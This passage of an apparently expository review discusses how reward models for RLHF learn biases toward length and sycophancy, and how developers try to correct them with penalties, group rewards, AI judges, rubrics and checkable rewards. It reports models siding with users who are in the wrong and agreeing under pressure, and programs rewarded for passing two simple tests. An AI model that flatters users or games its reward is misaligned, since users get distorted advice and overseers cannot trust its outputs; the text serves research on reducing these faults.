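Caveats make answers longer, which may explain the link. Suppose a careful answer of 200 tokens scores 10 and a blunt one of 150 tokens scores 9. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens lowers the careful answer's score to 2 and the blunt one's to 3. The blunt answer now scores higher, although the penalty measures only length.

Length and sycophancy may be linked in the same way. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage siding with the user on such questions, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

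Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses. For example, the hard part of RM-Bench, one of the tests used in *BiasReducer* (2026), pairs a better answer in a plain style with a worse one in a more elaborate style. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot reliably tell from any score on a fixed set whether a correction succeeded or instead moved the bias elsewhere or lowered quality. In their proof, changing the base model changes the outcome of training with the same corrected reward, but not the reward's score.

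Their re-examination of a published length correction shows how this can happen. When all prompts were pooled, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within a prompt the correlation often grew stronger, favouring short answers on one test and long ones on another. For one reward model, accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

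Of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, five reduced quality in at least one setting. Another twelve improved the quality of responses after optimisation, but their developers did not report enough about other traits to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen had no such measurement. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward with at least two base models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. This takes more computing than an ordinary benchmark, and can reveal changes only in the traits being measured.

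### Rewards for several groups

Some leanings are disagreements between people, and a penalty treats them as errors. A developer who knows which group each labeller belongs to can instead fit a separate reward for each group and combine the rewards by an explicit rule. Suppose 60% of users belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and the groups' rewards for three responses are as follows.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Weighted average | Lower of the two |
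|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0 | 1.32 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.0 |

A has the best average, but C is best for a developer who wants neither group to do badly. The developer can't see this choice from a single reward fitted to everyone's labels.

The second rule has a serious weakness because it relies on comparing the groups' scores, and the right comparison can't be determined from the labels. The fit depends only on differences in reward, so group 2's labels would fit equally well if 2 were added to all of its scores. The lower scores would then be 2.0 for A and 1.5 for C, and A would win. The developer must therefore decide how to compare the scores before using the rule to protect the worse-off group.

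Separate rewards also need enough labels from each group. Even in Community Alignment, the average labeller made far too few comparisons to fit a detailed reward for one person without using other people's comparisons. With enough data, training may still lose much of what distinguished a group, as it did with PLURAL's national models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs no information about groups. Their reward model predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number, and a wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the response. A developer can then rank responses by a low point in the distribution, which avoids those that some people would strongly dislike. This could also favour bland answers, and it does not solve the problem of the college grant, where the labels don't show how much is at stake for each student.

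### AI judges and rubrics

Replacing labellers with an AI judge removes human leanings only if the judge doesn't share them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces the problem to people's preferences and takes this as support for using feedback from explicit rules or models. But the AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured sycophancy more than people did, and GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback suggest that AI judges, like people, prefer familiar text.

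Papadatos and Freedman found that best-of-N sampling made feedback on poems less sycophantic with a reward model trained only on AI preferences, but more sycophantic with one trained on a mixture of human and AI preferences. They suggest that the absence of direct human bias might explain this. However, the first reward model was also smaller, and the AI that supplied its preferences was itself somewhat sycophantic, so the comparison can't show which source of preferences is better.

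Developers can reduce some of the leanings that AI judges add. Song lists several methods: showing the responses in both orders, adjusting for length, using a judge from a different model family, and combining the verdicts of several judges. Combining judges removes errors that differ between them but keeps the ones they share. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* likewise reports that using a group of reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it.

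A rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores separately, makes it harder for an unnamed trait to influence the result. The AI judges that rewarded completeness rather than length had such a list, and people can use one too. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, labellers scored correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. One set of weights that Min and colleagues took from its developers combines them as

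r = 1.04 · correctness + 0.46 · coherence + 0.47 · complexity − 0.33 · verbosity

An extra point of verbosity thus cancels about a third of a point of correctness. The labellers only report how wordy an answer is, and the developer decides whether wordiness should raise or lower its score. This makes a leaning towards length visible and easy to change, although labellers may still score confident answers too highly for correctness. A rubric also takes more effort per answer, and it leaves out any merit that its writer did not list.

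### How far automatic checks can reach

A program can check a sum or a proof without relying on anyone's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* argues that if a reward based on such a check favours the wrong answer, the fault lies in how someone specified the check. Such a fault occurred when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests.

Adding checkable rewards to a model's training does not necessarily remove a leaning it already has. OLMo 3 was about as sycophantic after its final stage of training, which used such rewards, as it was before. That stage would have reduced sycophancy directly only if its tasks had included users who disputed correct answers.

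Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, extended automatic checks to questions of opinion by testing consistency instead of truth. For each question, they prepared two passages of evidence that supported opposite conclusions and recorded the model's answer to each. They then added a claim from a supposed authority, who always asserted the same opinion, and a separate classifier checked whether the model's new answer matched its earlier one. They rewarded answers that followed the evidence and did not shift under pressure, and penalised hedging and agreement with the authority. For mathematics and physics, they added a term for correctness to the reward.

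After reinforcement learning with this reward, five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed a user's wrong suggestion less often on a separate test, although the training had not included this kind of pressure. The rates fell from 69–80% to 53–64%. The models did not improve at challenging a user's framing of a question or at avoiding sycophancy about moral conduct, where people seem to like agreement most.

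The method also needed careful tuning, because without safeguards the models drifted towards short, noncommittal answers of fewer than 60 tokens. None of the reward was learned from human preferences, so the experiment does not show how subtracting an agreement penalty from an ordinary learned reward would affect helpfulness.

A program can't check much of what people want from advice or a story. It can verify that a letter is under 200 words and names the right person, but not that it is consoling. If a developer rewards only the checkable parts, the reward doesn't encourage the model to get the rest right. Adding a judge for the rest brings that judge's leanings back into the reward.

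### Whether a correction only changes whose leanings count

All these methods rely on someone's idea of a good answer, usually the developer's, so they may replace the labellers' leanings with the developer's own. Min and colleagues unintentionally provide an example. When they filled their trusted set with comparisons in which the longer helpful answer had won, the AUC for finding length-biased labels fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing, because the same calculation now tended to flag the sound labels. Lamparth and colleagues accept that preference data alone cannot fully settle whether a trait such as length is part of quality, so a developer who corrects for it has already taken a view.

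A correction may change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this of their own methods, and they could check it because they had taught participants what the game rewarded. With advice or poetry, nobody has independent knowledge of what the labellers prefer. If labellers choose differently after a change of wording, the new wording may have helped them express what they already wanted, or it may have changed what they want.

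A second reply is that uncorrected labels already reflect the developer's choices. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first because OpenAI told them to, and the wording of any question can affect the answers. Corrections therefore don't introduce the developer's influence for the first time, but each one still needs its own justification.

The most persuasive reply is that a correction can serve the labellers' own aims. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that people often choose responses that agree with them without wanting models to be sycophantic overall. A correction for tone would likewise have helped Hosking's crowdworkers, who were trying to find errors. Developers could test this more widely by showing labellers the effect of a correction and asking whether they endorse it.

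The penalty in Theorem 6 is a more limited defence, because it changes the trained model as little as possible. But it uses the base model's rate of agreement as the acceptable level, and nobody chose that rate because it was right. Someone must also decide which beliefs are false, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for politics. Coyne would give the political decision to a representative group with binding authority. If the company published a written rubric or penalty, outsiders could at least see the developer's choice and dispute it.
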